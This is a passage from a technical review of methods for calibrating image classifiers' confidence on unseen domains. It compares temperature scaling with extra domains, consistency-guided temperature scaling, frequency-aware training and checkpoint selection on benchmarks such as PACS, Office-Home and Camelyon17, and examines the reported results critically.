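Extra domains helped much more on DomainNet, where source-only calibration barely reduced the average ECE and the nearest-cluster method reduced it by more than half. On Office-Home, the four methods with extra domains differed by less than half a point on average, so a single pooled temperature did nearly as well as the more elaborate methods.

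### The improvement ratio

To compare results across datasets, Gong and colleagues define the improvement ratio, the share of the gap between source-only and oracle calibration that a method closes:

$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{source-only}}-\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{method}}}{\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{source-only}}-\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{oracle}}}$$

For the ensemble on Office-Home, the ratio is (10.45 − 6.53)/(10.45 − 3.94) = 0.60. A ratio of zero means the method did no better than source-only calibration, and a negative ratio means it did worse. On DomainNet, the ratio is 0.70 for the nearest-cluster method, 0.69 for the ensemble, 0.61 for set-level calibration and 0.51 for regression.

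The ratio of 0.60 somewhat overstates the ensemble's improvement, because source-only calibration on Office-Home was worse than no calibration. The ensemble closes only 45% of the gap when the gap is measured from the uncalibrated ECE of 8.66%. On DomainNet, the choice of starting point makes almost no difference.

Calculated separately for each target, the ensemble's ratio on Office-Home is 0.48 for clipart, 0.92 for art, 0.79 for product images and 0.05 for real-world images. On DomainNet, it is 0.53 for quickdraw, 0.66 for infographics, 0.93 for sketches, 0.65 for clipart, 0.93 for paintings and 0.35 for real photographs. In both datasets, the domains at the two ends of the realism scale have the lowest ratios.

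Gong and colleagues noticed the same pattern in the ECE itself and attributed it to overlap between domains. Art lies between clipart and product images, so it has neighbours on both sides to calibrate on, while clipart and photographs have them on only one side. The explanation is plausible, but they ranked the domains by eye and didn't measure overlap. Clipart in DomainNet also has a lower ratio than its middle position would suggest.

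### When extra domains make calibration worse

The ensemble was worse than no calibration in four of the 12 Office-Home splits. In one of these, the source was product images, the target was real-world images, and the calibration domains were art and clipart. The ECE was 4.59% without calibration, 7.88% with the ensemble and 10.83% with set-level calibration. When clipart was the source and art and product images were the calibration domains, the ensemble reduced the ECE on real-world images from 5.86% to 3.82%.

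Difficult drawings probably cause much of this damage. A network that makes many mistakes on them needs a high temperature there, and the same temperature may make it underconfident on photographs, which it recognises more easily. Gong and colleagues don't report the temperatures, but their results on DomainNet fit this explanation. Of the ten splits with real photographs as the target, four have quickdraw as a source domain, and set-level calibration had a lower ECE than source-only calibration in all four. The other six have quickdraw as a calibration domain, and set-level calibration had a higher ECE in all six, averaging 16.4% compared with 9.1% for source-only calibration. Moving quickdraw also changes the classifier, so these results don't isolate the effect of the calibration domains.

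The nearest-cluster method reduced the average over the same six splits from 16.4% to 9.6%, presumably because most photos were assigned temperatures from groups with few quickdraw drawings. This is about the same as source-only calibration achieved on those splits.

The nearest-cluster method had a higher ECE than source-only calibration on six of the 60 DomainNet splits, set-level calibration on ten and regression on 15. Regression also had the largest failure. With infographics and paintings as the source and real photographs as the target, its ECE was 24.13%, compared with 7.32% for source-only calibration. This may be because regression fits so many coefficients to nine points.

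The bound also allows for this kind of harm. Suppose the calibration images already match the target exactly, so the variance of the weights is zero. Adding an equal number of images that look nothing like the target gives the original images a weight of two and the new ones a weight of zero, which raises the variance to one. A new domain therefore helps only if it resembles target images that the existing calibration domains don't cover.

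### Variation between splits and between samples

Gong and colleagues tested each split 1,000 times on randomly chosen target images, using 1,500 images per test on Office-Home and 10,000 on DomainNet. The standard deviation of the ECE within a split was always below 1 point on Office-Home and below 0.4 points on DomainNet. Across all splits and samples, the ensemble's ECE had a standard deviation of 3.20 points on Office-Home and 3.67 on DomainNet. The choice of domains therefore affects the ECE much more than the choice of test images. On Office-Home, the ensemble's ECE ranged from 3.04% (real-world to art) to 12.53% (art to clipart).

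The variation within a split probably understates even the variation due to chance. Art has only about 1,940 test images, so random sets of 1,500 share most of their images unless they are drawn with replacement. The standard deviations for art are indeed the smallest. Every repeat also uses the same trained network, so the results leave out any variation from retraining.

Anyone using these methods on a new domain should therefore look at the variation between splits. Even that range may be too narrow, because the 12 Office-Home splits reuse the same four domains and four classifiers.

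### The comparison with TransCal

Gong and colleagues' main result is an average ECE of 6.53% on Office-Home for the ensemble, compared with 15.39% for TransCal, which relies on unlabelled target images. However, they copied the TransCal results from Wang and colleagues instead of running TransCal on their own classifiers. Wang and colleagues had calibrated ResNet-50 networks adapted to the target with CDAN.

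Wang and colleagues' networks were much worse calibrated to begin with, with an average ECE of 27.9% over the 12 pairs of domains, compared with 8.66% for Gong and colleagues' networks. Gong and colleagues' networks had a lower ECE without any calibration than Wang and colleagues' had after TransCal. This difference in starting point accounts for 6.73 of the 8.86 points.

The comparison with weighted temperature scaling has a similar problem. Gong and colleagues list its average ECE as 9.78%, a figure from Pampari and Ermon, who also adapted a ResNet-50 with CDAN. But Pampari and Ermon's networks had an average ECE of only 10.3% before calibration. Two papers with the same network design and adaptation method thus started from 10.3% and 27.9%, so a difference of a few points between papers is weak evidence that one calibration method is better than another.

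Gong and colleagues make the comparison fairer by calculating each method's improvement ratio from the source-only and oracle results in that method's own paper. The ratio is 0.60 for the ensemble, 0.25 for TransCal and −0.03 for weighted temperature scaling. These figures favour extra labelled domains, but only a test on the same classifiers could show how much of the advantage comes from the calibration method.

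The copied figures may also contain an error. For the pairs with real-world images as the source, Wang and colleagues' main table lists TransCal's ECE as 21.6% on art, 4.5% on clipart and 15.6% on product images, but their appendix lists 9.1%, 21.6% and 4.5%. Several other rows of the main table also look shifted by one column relative to the appendix. If the appendix is right, TransCal reduced the ECE from real-world to product images to 4.5% instead of raising it. TransCal's average over all 12 pairs would be 15.6%, so the headline difference would hardly change.

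### Training on the extra domains instead

Domains kept for calibration can't be used to train the classifier. In *Supplementary Materials for Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, Gong, Lin and colleagues therefore also trained and calibrated on the same three Office-Home domains and tested on the fourth. The table compares the results, in per cent, with those of the ensemble from the main experiment.

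| | Clipart | Art | Product | Real-world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one source domain | 37.97 | 45.78 | 60.14 | 62.30 | 51.55 |
| Accuracy, three source domains | 45.03 | 59.17 | 73.66 | 75.55 | 63.35 |
| ECE, one source domain and two calibration domains | 11.31 | 4.14 | 4.69 | 5.98 | 6.53 |
| ECE, three source domains | 16.01 | 5.64 | 2.80 | 3.35 | 6.95 |

Keeping two domains out of training lowered average ECE by 0.42 points and accuracy by 11.8 points. Choi and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy when they re-tested the methods on PACS. The small advantage in ECE comes from clipart and art. On product and real-world images, training on three domains gave both higher accuracy and lower ECE.

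For most purposes, training on all three domains looks better than keeping some for calibration. Keeping some makes more sense when someone has a classifier they can't retrain, or when the target domain is very unlike the training data and reliable confidence matters more than accuracy.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether calibration on extra domains still helps a network trained for domain generalisation. They collected images from the computer game StarCraft II, with ten maps as the domains and six formations of units as the classes. They trained on four maps, calibrated on four others and tested on the last two. With ordinary features, calibration reduced the ECE from 23.36% to 6.30%, compared with 5.17% for the oracle. With features trained to work across maps, calibration reduced it from 11.63% to 4.41%, compared with 2.96% for the oracle. The two approaches therefore worked well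 together, at least in this one artificial setting.

### A temperature for each image

Yu and colleagues developed a related method, multi-domain temperature scaling, for cases with labelled images from many domains. It has three steps:

1. Fit a separate temperature T_k on each calibration domain k.
2. Label every calibration image with its domain's temperature, and fit a linear model that predicts this temperature from the image's features.
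3. Use the model to predict a temperature for each new image, and divide the image's logits by it.

If f(x) is the list of features that the network computes for image x, the second step finds the coefficients

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{k}\sum_{i} \bigl(\theta^{\top} f(x_{i,k}) - T_k\bigr)^2$$

and the predicted temperature for a new image is θ̂ᵀf(x). A new image doesn't need a domain label, because the model works from its features alone.

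The method resembles Gong and colleagues' regression but fits the linear model to every calibration image instead of eight or nine group averages, which may explain why it is more stable. On RxRx1, Yu and colleagues replaced the ordinary linear fit with four other kinds of regression, and each network's ECE on unseen batches changed by less than half a point.

They tested the method on three datasets. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of distortion at five levels of severity. Together with the undistorted photographs, this makes 76 domains. They calibrated on the undistorted photographs and the mildest and strongest distortions, then tested on the three levels in between. On RxRx1, they calibrated on four laboratory batches and tested on 14 others. GLDv2 contains pictures of landmarks from 823 collections. They trained on 500 of these. Of the other 323, 44 had at least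 300 images, and they used 30 of those for calibration and 14 for testing.

The table shows the ECE in per cent on unseen domains, calculated for each domain and then averaged. The single temperature is the same as Gong and colleagues' set-level calibration. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer design than ResNet. DenseNet is a convolutional network, like ResNet.

| Dataset and network | No calibration | One temperature for all images | One temperature per image |
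|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 6.87 | 5.70 | 4.55 |
| ImageNet-C, ViT-Base | 4.09 | 4.01 | 3.86 |
| RxRx1, ResNet-50 | 26.22 | 13.78 | 5.25 |
| RxRx1, DenseNet-121 | 24.49 | 13.08 | 5.38 |
| GLDv2, ResNet-50 | 11.36 | 10.75 | 9.76 |
| GLDv2, ViT-Small | 11.00 | 9.65 | 9.01 |

The method had the lowest average ECE for every network tested, but the improvement was large only on RxRx1. There, the calibration batches include every cell type found in the test batches. Cell types look different, so the linear model can probably learn a suitable temperature for each one. A batch with a new cell type would be a harder test.

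ImageNet-C is also a favourable case, because the unseen severities lie between two levels that the method has already seen. All its domains contain distorted copies of the same photographs, so many test pictures appear in the calibration data at another severity. The results show that the method can interpolate between known severity levels, but not how it would handle a new kind of distortion or a stronger one.

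The small improvements on GLDv2 are hard to interpret because chance raises the ECE of small domains. Yu and colleagues use 20 bins, so if a collection of 300 images filled them evenly, each bin would hold 15 images, and even a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of about 8%. The actual collections may be larger and the bins uneven, but much of the remaining ECE of 9% to 10% could be due to chance.

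The averages also include some losses. In all three datasets, the method did better than a single temperature in more than half of the unseen domains and slightly worse in the others. The largest gains came in domains where a single temperature left an ECE above 8%. Yu and colleagues don't report source-only or oracle results for the unseen domains, so one can't calculate an improvement ratio to compare with Gong and colleagues'.

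Yu and colleagues also used a network's mean confidence on each unseen domain to predict its accuracy there, which requires no labels from that domain. For ResNet-50 on RxRx1, the average prediction error was 26.20 points without calibration, 13.66 with a single temperature and 4.76 with a temperature per image. One of their figures for ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50, must be wrong. With a single temperature, they report a prediction error of 12.88 points and an ECE of 11.80%, but the average ECE can't be smaller than the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy.

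Their theoretical bound, like Gong and colleagues', depends on how closely the calibration domains resemble the target. It limits the error, measured as the difference between the confidence a method gives and the confidence that the best possible correction for each domain would give. The error on a new domain is at most a weighted average of the errors on the calibration domains, plus terms for the distance between the new domain and the closest mixture of calibration domains, the error that even the best shared correction would make, and the limited number of images. A hospital whose staining is partway between that of two known hospitals could be close to such a mixture, but one with an entirely new stain might not be.

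## Experiments that hold out one domain and calibrate on the training domains

The methods in this section need the least data, because they use only labelled images from the source domains. One can therefore apply them before seeing any image from the new domain, and can still train on every available domain. A network makes too few of the mistakes on held-back source images that it will make elsewhere, so each method needs a way to imitate a new domain.

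Choi and colleagues compared such methods on ResNet-18 networks fine-tuned on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Digits-DG, with one domain held out for testing each time. They applied seven calibration methods and an oracle to each network, and also tested it uncalibrated. They computed the ECE with ten bins and averaged each result over five runs. None of the methods changes which class is most probable, so all have the same accuracy and any difference in ECE comes from the calibration.

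Four of the seven methods are the cluster and per-image methods of Gong and colleagues and Yu and colleagues. These were designed to use labelled domains kept out of training, but here they had to use held-back images from the training domains. The other three are an ordinary source-only temperature, a temperature fitted on noisy images, and Choi and colleagues' own method, consistency-guided temperature scaling (CTS).

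### Fitting the temperature on noisy images

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, imitate a new domain by adding noise to the validation images:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on the validation images, and mark ten evenly spaced levels between chance (one divided by the number of classes) and this accuracy.
2. For each level, add random Gaussian noise to every pixel, and adjust its variance until accuracy falls to that level.
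3. Pool the ten noisy copies, keep the original labels, and fit the temperature on all of them.

The levels determine how much the method softens the probabilities. PACS has seven classes, so chance accuracy is 14.3%. If accuracy on the source validation images is 95%, the ten copies have an average accuracy of about 55%. The fitted temperature therefore suits a network that is wrong on nearly half its images, whatever the target domain is.

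Tomani and colleagues tested their method on artificially distorted images. For one network, a VGG19 trained on CIFAR-10, the average ECE on rotated, sheared, shifted and zoomed images was 32.3% without calibration, 15.8% with an ordinary temperature and 5.3% with a temperature fitted on noisy copies of the calibration images. This test favours the method because most of the distortions grow in ten steps until accuracy is near chance, much as the noise does in the calibration images.

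The noisy copies helped less on ImageNet pictures with blur, fog, snow and similar distortions. Compared with an ordinary temperature, they lowered the ECE for five of seven networks, left it almost unchanged for one, and raised it from 4.5% to 9.3% for a VGG19 trained on ImageNet.

A temperature fitted on noisy copies also did badly on undistorted ImageNet pictures, where the ECE was about as high as without calibration. Tomani and colleagues suspect that one parameter can't suit every level of shift. They recommend combining the noisy copies with isotonic regression, which uses a rising step function to map each confidence to a new one. This kept the ECE low on undistorted pictures too, but isotonic regression can change the predicted class. Choi and colleagues tested only the version with a single temperature.

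### Consistency-guided temperature scaling

CTS imitates a new domain by changing a picture's style. The alteration takes place inside the network, after the first block of layers, where the picture has become a set of grids of numbers called channels. For each channel z, let μ be the mean over all positions in the grid and σ the standard deviation. Then

$$z = \sigma\cdot\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \mu$$

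Choi and colleagues treat μ and σ as the picture's style and the fraction as its content, a split that comes from earlier work on transferring style between pictures. Suppose a channel has four positions, with the values 1, 1, 3 and 3. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1, so its content is −1, −1, 1 and 1. If another picture has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in this channel, giving its style to the first picture produces 6, 6, 14 and 14, which keeps the pattern but changes its level and contrast.

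CTS works with pairs of source validation images that belong to the same class. For images i and j, it computes three predictions: one for image i as it is, one with the style of j and the content of i, and one with the style of i and the content of j. Two penalties measure how far the altered predictions are from the original:

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{style}} &= \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_T(y\mid s_i,c_i)\,\|\,p(y\mid s_j,c_i)\bigr)\\
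L_{\text{content}} &= \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_T(y\mid s_i,c_i)\,\|\,p(y\mid s_i,c_j)\bigr)
\end{aligned}$$

Here s is the style, c is the content, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also served to compare the PACS domains. The temperature applies only to the original prediction. CTS then chooses

$$T^{*} = \arg\min_T \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(L_{\text{NLL}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{style}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{content}}\bigr)$$

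When λ₁ and λ₂ are zero, this is source-only calibration. The penalties raise the temperature if predictions are less certain on altered images. For example, suppose an image has the earlier logits, (3, 1, 0), and gets probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in another style. The style penalty is then 0.27 at T = 1 but only 0.03 at T = 2. If the new style leaves the prediction unchanged, the penalty is already zero at T = 1, so it does not raise the temperature.

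The penalties are based on a link between unstable predictions and overconfidence, which Choi and colleagues found both when they changed the style of PACS pictures and when they added increasingly strong noise to the content of each test picture. But the penalties contain no information about accuracy on the new domain, so how far they raise the temperature depends on λ₁ and λ₂. Choi and colleagues set these for each dataset using its validation images. Choosing the values with the lowest NLL on those images wouldn't work, because source-only calibration already minimises that loss.

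### Average results on four datasets

The table shows Choi and colleagues' average ECE in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals over the five runs.

| Calibration | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Digits-DG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.83 ± 0.45 | 16.93 ± 0.38 | 10.47 ± 0.21 | 12.55 ± 0.17 |
| Source-only temperature | 9.06 ± 0.47 | 14.00 ± 0.39 | 9.79 ± 0.19 | 11.08 ± 0.15 |
| Noisy images | 9.19 ± 1.19 | 15.13 ± 0.91 | 6.04 ± 0.62 | 7.32 ± 0.93 |
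| Temperature per image | 9.50 ± 0.88 | 13.08 ± 0.38 | 10.30 ± 0.42 | 10.85 ± 0.19 |
| Nearest cluster | 8.80 ± 0.44 | 13.73 ± 0.43 | 9.81 ± 0.16 | 10.96 ± 0.12 |
| Regression | 8.81 ± 0.61 | 13.89 ± 0.51 | 10.23 ± 0.41 | 11.19 ± 0.18 |
| Ensemble | 9.06 ± 0.41 | 13.86 ± 0.43 | 10.12 ± 0.23 | 11.11 ± 0.15 |
| CTS | 4.31 ± 0.93 | 12.90 ± 0.81 | 4.75 ± 0.52 | 6.53 ± 0.31 |
| Oracle | 3.60 ± 0.24 | 8.69 ± 0.19 | 3.05 ± 0.31 | 4.74 ± 0.11 |

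Apart from the oracle, CTS has the lowest average on every dataset. Its advantage is clear on PACS and Office-Home. On VLCS, its average is only 0.18 points lower than that of a temperature per image, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. On Digits-DG, its interval overlaps with that of the noisy images.

The cluster and per-image methods are never more than a point better than a single source-only temperature. This is because the network has trained on all three source domains, so it makes few mistakes in any group of the held-back images used for calibration, and the temperatures for the groups are probably all too low for a new domain. These results therefore don't contradict the improvements that Gong and colleagues and Yu and colleagues found with domains kept out of training.

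Choi and colleagues also trained networks on a single PACS domain. Two of the average ECEs they list for this setup are 12.98% and 13.82%, well above the 4.31% that CTS achieved with three source domains. Training on a single domain also made the networks much less accurate, so the calibration method alone doesn't explain the difference.

### Easy targets and the harm to photos

The results for single targets show a weakness of CTS that the averages hide.

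| Dataset and target | None | Source-only | Noisy images | CTS | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS: art painting | 11.07 | 9.70 | 8.24 | 3.20 | 3.82 |
| PACS: cartoon | 12.32 | 11.30 | 6.33 | 3.05 | 5.34 |
| PACS: photo | 1.30 | 1.01 | 15.70 | 8.59 | 1.15 |
| PACS: sketch | 14.62 | 14.21 | 6.49 | 2.38 | 4.07 |
| VLCS: Caltech101 | 2.31 | 5.38 | 18.30 | 11.30 | 2.15 |
| VLCS: LabelMe | 32.01 | 29.03 | 23.84 | 24.09 | 15.10 |
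| VLCS: VOC2007 | 12.68 | 7.01 | 9.04 | 6.01 | 6.96 |
| VLCS: SUN09 | 20.71 | 14.57 | 9.32 | 10.18 | 10.53 |
| Office-Home: art | 12.22 | 11.41 | 7.52 | 4.56 | 3.07 |
| Office-Home: clipart | 17.14 | 16.47 | 10.66 | 8.33 | 4.26 |
| Office-Home: product | 6.27 | 5.54 | 2.96 | 3.24 | 2.28 |
| Office-Home: real-world | 6.25 | 5.75 | 3.02 | 2.88 | 2.59 |
| Digits-DG: MNIST | 1.65 | 1.13 | 7.88 | 2.05 | 1.50 |
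| Digits-DG: MNIST-M | 23.64 | 21.21 | 4.98 | 12.50 | 6.04 |
| Digits-DG: SVHN | 18.10 | 16.60 | 4.68 | 9.68 | 6.77 |
| Digits-DG: SYN | 6.79 | 5.38 | 11.73 | 1.89 | 4.64 |

CTS raised the ECE on PACS photos from 1.30% without calibration to 8.59%. It had a lower ECE than source-only calibration on 13 of the 16 targets, all except photos, Caltech101 and MNIST. These three are the easiest targets in their datasets, with accuracies of about 96% to 98% in the earlier studies. Office-Home has no target that easy, and CTS helped on all four of its targets.

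On photos, CTS probably made the network underconfident. In any bin, confidence can exceed accuracy by no more than the bin's error rate, so overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the network's overall error rate. Cappio Borlino and colleagues' ResNet-18 was wrong on 4.2% of photos. If Choi and colleagues' network was about as accurate, underconfidence contributed at least 4.4 of the 8.59 points of ECE on photos and at least 11.5 of the 15.70 points on the noisy images.

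Choi and colleagues attribute the harm to pre-training on ImageNet, which their method cannot account for. When photos are held out, swapping styles between paintings, cartoons and sketches probably changes many predictions, which raises the temperature even though the network needs no correction on photos.

Calibrating on the noisy images did more harm on all three easy targets, as expected from a temperature that suits a network near 55% accuracy. It did better than CTS on MNIST-M and SVHN, where Zhou and colleagues measured accuracies of about 60%. So Tomani and colleagues' method works well when the target happens to be about as hard as the noisy copies.

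Underconfidence is usually less harmful than overconfidence. In the earlier laboratory example, an underconfident network sends more slides to the pathologist but doesn't let more errors through. Underconfidence still matters when deciding whether to use CTS, because nobody knows in advance how hard a new domain will be. Compared with source-only calibration on PACS, CTS lowered the ECE by an average of 8.9 points on the three harder targets and raised it by 7.6 points on photos. If these changes held for new domains, CTS would lower the average ECE as long as no more than about half of those domains were as easy as photos.

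### Why the oracle isn't a lower limit on ECE

CTS had a lower ECE than the oracle on paintings, cartoons and sketches, and on three targets in other datasets. Even source-only calibration did slightly better than the oracle on photos and MNIST. This is possible because the oracle minimises the NLL, not the ECE.

To see what the oracle does achieve, let β = 1/T. The derivative of the NLL with respect to β is zero when

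$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{i,k}\,z_{i,k}$$

The left side is the average logit of the true class. The right side is what that average would be if the network's probabilities were correct. The oracle makes the two sides equal. This equality involves the logits of all classes, while the ECE depends only on how often the top class is right.

Suppose a network gives every image the logits (3, 1, 0), and the true class is the first, second or third with frequencies 0.70, 0.02 and 0.28. In most of its errors, the true class is the one it gave the lowest probability, which the NLL penalises heavily.

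| Temperature | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 70% | 70% | 0% | 0.916 |
| 2.0 | 63% | 70% | 7% | 0.904 |

The oracle's temperature of about 2 leaves the network underconfident, while a temperature of 1.57 would have calibrated it. Something similar may have happened on PACS sketches, but the ECE alone doesn't show whether the network was under- or overconfident there at the oracle's temperature.

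A temperature chosen to minimise ECE on the target images would give the lowest ECE that any single-temperature method, including CTS, could reach on them. The existing oracle gives a lower limit on NLL instead, because Choi and colleagues fit it on the test images. If they had ranked the methods by NLL, CTS couldn't have beaten the oracle on any target.

The oracle's ECE on LabelMe is also far from zero, at 15.10%, possibly in part because VLCS gives each image only one label. If a network confidently names an object in the scene other than the labelled one, its prediction is scored as a confident error, and such errors raise the oracle's temperature for all images.

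### What the style and content penalties contribute

Choi and colleagues removed parts of CTS to see how much each contributes. They also tested a simpler method that penalizes differences between the network's predictions for two images of the same class, without separating style from content. The table gives the average ECE in per cent.

| Penalty | PACS | Office-Home | Digits-DG | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
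| None (source-only) | 9.06 | 9.79 | 11.08 | 14.00 |
| Same-class differences | 6.27 | 5.25 | 6.96 | 13.70 |
| Style only | 5.09 | 5.51 | 6.82 | 13.10 |
| Content only | 5.47 | 5.36 | 7.13 | 13.19 |
| Style and content | 4.31 | 4.75 | 6.53 | 12.90 |

The style penalty did better than the content penalty on PACS and Digits-DG, whose domains differ mainly in appearance. The content penalty was slightly better on Office-Home. Using both penalties together gave the lowest ECE on every dataset.

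But the simple penalty achieved about 90% of the full improvement on Office-Home and Digits-DG, and 59% on PACS. The split into style and content therefore matters mostly on PACS. Much of the remaining benefit may come from the higher temperature that any such penalty produces. One could test this by multiplying the source-only temperature by a fixed factor and comparing the result with CTS.

CTS can also be applied after training with a method designed for new domains. On PACS, Choi and colleagues used it with MixStyle and with DSU, two methods that vary the style of the features during training, and it lowered the ECE in both cases.

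### Training with filtered images

Zhang and colleagues developed frequency-aware gradient rectification (FGR) to prevent overconfidence during training. They assume that networks become overconfident on new domains because they rely on fine detail, such as noise or texture, that is specific to the source images.

In each epoch, FGR removes fine detail from a random 10% of the training images on Office-Home and 5% on the other datasets. Like strong JPEG compression, it divides each image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, calculates how strongly patterns of different fineness appear in each block, and rounds these values coarsely, which removes most of the finest patterns.

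Filtering can make the network underconfident on ordinary source images, so FGR uses two losses. The main loss is a classification loss on all images, which gives less weight to those the network already classifies with high confidence. The other is a smooth version of the ECE, calculated on the unfiltered images. Let g be the gradient of the main loss and h that of the calibration loss. Training moves the network's parameters against the gradient, so a step along g also lowers the calibration loss if g · h is positive. If it is negative, FGR replaces g with

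$$g' = g - \frac{g\cdot h}{\|h\|^2}\,h$$

For example, if g = (2, 1) and h = (−1, 1), then g · h = −1 and g′ = (1.5, 1.5). Because g′ · h = 0, a small step along g′ lowers the main loss without raising the calibration loss, to a first approximation. This protects calibration only on the source domains, so any benefit on a new domain has to come from the filtering and the main loss.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Office-Home, holding out one domain at a time for testing. They measured calibration with 15 bins and ran each experiment three times. They used no target images for training, and chose both the settings and the temperature on source validation images. The table gives averages over the four target domains, in per cent. The two focal losses and BSCE-GRA are alternative training losses that reduce overconfidence.

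| Training | Accuracy, source | Accuracy, target | ECE, target | ECE, target, with source-only temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.22 | 34.20 | 36.45 | 15.11 |
| Focal loss (FLSD-53) | 63.44 | 33.31 | 22.92 | 17.03 |
| Dual focal loss | 63.06 | 34.17 | 22.91 | 14.51 |
| BSCE-GRA | 61.81 | 32.55 | 21.09 | 15.29 |
| FGR | 63.19 | 34.03 | 20.41 | 13.93 |

FGR had the lowest ECE in both columns, but fitting a temperature on the source domains only lowered ECE much more than any change to training. Ordinary training followed by temperature scaling reached 15.11%, compared with 20.41% for FGR without temperature scaling. When both used it, FGR was only 1.2 points better than ordinary training. It was 0.6 points better than the dual focal loss, which FGR uses as its main loss, so filtering and projection added little here.

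These networks were also unusually inaccurate. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ResNet-50 correctly classified 67.5% of images from unseen Office-Home domains, about twice as many as these networks did. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.1, the same rate they used to train networks from scratch. This may have erased much of what the network had learned from ImageNet. It is unclear whether FGR would still help a network with normal accuracy.

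On Camelyon17, FGR's ECE was 2.36%, compared with 12.23% for ordinary training and 2.62% for Mixup, an older technique that trains on blends of two images. In their test of FGR's components, however, Zhang and colleagues report 1.14% for the complete method on the same dataset. The two FGR figures differ by more than FGR's advantage over Mixup. Their validation set has 69,137 patches, close to the 68,464 in the two WILDS validation sets combined, so it may include the fourth hospital. If so, the settings and temperatures for Camelyon17 relied on labelled data from outside the training domains.

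FGR's effect also depended on the network. With a small vision transformer, it lowered the ECE at the test hospital from 16.27% to 10.14% but reduced accuracy from 82.37% to 75.99%. Using the dual focal loss alone gave a lower ECE of 9.15%, with an accuracy of 72.93%.

### Choosing among saved versions of a network

During training, researchers usually save the network at regular intervals and keep the version with the highest accuracy on source validation images. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, asked whether a different choice would improve calibration on a new domain. They considered every version within 0.5 percentage points of the best source accuracy. For each one, they calculated the NLL and the calibration error by class on source images and rescaled both to run from 0 to 1. They then chose the version for which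 the larger of the two was smallest.

Liu and colleagues applied this rule to 540 training runs, each with 51 saved versions of the model. The runs covered five training methods and used each domain of PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita as the target. The team developed the rule on PACS, then tested it on the 360 runs from the other two datasets. In that test, average ECE on the target fell by 0.24 points, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.40. Accuracy rose by 0.21 points, but the interval for that change includes zero.

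Their ECE squares the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a gap of 15 points counts as only 2.25%. This is why their average on Office-Home, 2.77% before the new choice and 2.48% after, looks lower than Choi and colleagues' oracle. The networks were poorly calibrated. Even after the new choice, their average NLL there was 4.24, worse than the 4.17 from giving each of the 65 classes the same probability. Temperature scaling would presumably have helped these networks far more than choosing a different version.

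The rule needs the limit on accuracy. When Liu and colleagues chose the version with the lowest source ECE regardless of accuracy, they got the untrained network in 94.4% of the Office-Home runs. That network was right on about 2.5% of target images and had correspondingly low confidence. Even with the limit, 76 of the 540 runs lost at least one point of accuracy on the target, because a small difference in accuracy on source images can be larger on a new domain.

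### Fine-tuned vision-language models

Recent calibration work often starts from CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". Its training images came from the web and presumably included many drawings and paintings, so PACS and Office-Home probably test it on styles that were in its training data.

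Fine-tuning can make CLIP's calibration worse. Prompt tuning, a popular technique, leaves the network unchanged and improves the text that images are compared with. *M-PFT* (2026) reports results on classes absent from fine-tuning, averaged over ten datasets. CLIP's ECE was 4.43% without fine-tuning and 12.63% with the prompt-tuning method CoOp. The paper's method, which changes the training loss, reached 3.86% with CLIP. The paper's tests on new domains use five variants of ImageNet, so they don't show how the method would perform on PACS.

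*Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) links this loss of calibration to how fine-tuning shifts the logits. Calibration error tends to rise with the size of the shift, and the paper uses the shift to correct the model's confidence. It reports better calibration for several fine-tuning methods, including in tests on new domains.

In *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?*, Singha, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2025) study federated learning, in which several clients, such as hospitals, train on their own images and a server averages their parameters. Their datasets include PACS, Office-Home and VLCS. Prompt tuning was less well calibrated in this setting. On CIFAR-100, the ECE of CoOp, a prompt-tuning method, was 1.93% when all images were in one place and 9.27% when they were spread over clients. Adding small trainable parts to the network generally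 gave a better balance of accuracy and calibration.

For PACS, Office-Home and VLCS, Singha and colleagues assign different domains to different clients, measure the ECE at each client and average the results. A client's test images may therefore come from a domain that it or another client trained on. In Choi and colleagues' test, by contrast, no training or calibration images come from the target domain.

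## Calibration across hospitals as a guide to accuracy on Camelyon17

The methods discussed so far try to make a network's confidence reliable on a new domain. Wald and colleagues instead calibrate a network at several training hospitals in the hope that it will classify more patches correctly at a new one. Temperature scaling can't achieve this because it never changes which class the network predicts, so they need methods that can.

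### When the same score means different things

Suppose a network gives 1,000 patches from each of two hospitals a tumour probability of 0.9, and 850 patches from the first hospital and 950 from the second contain tumour. The pooled rate is 90%, so the network looks perfectly calibrated when the two hospitals are combined.

Wald and colleagues argue that such a difference is a reason to suspect that the network relies on an unstable feature. They call a feature spurious if its relation to the label changes from one domain to another. In their lung cancer example, smoking causes the disease and the disease causes certain infections visible on a chest X-ray, and neither relation depends on the hospital. Technicians also put marks on X-rays, which may correlate with illness at one hospital but not at another. If a network has learned to use the marks, the same score will correspond to different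 probabilities of illness at different hospitals, and its predictions may be completely unreliable at a new one.

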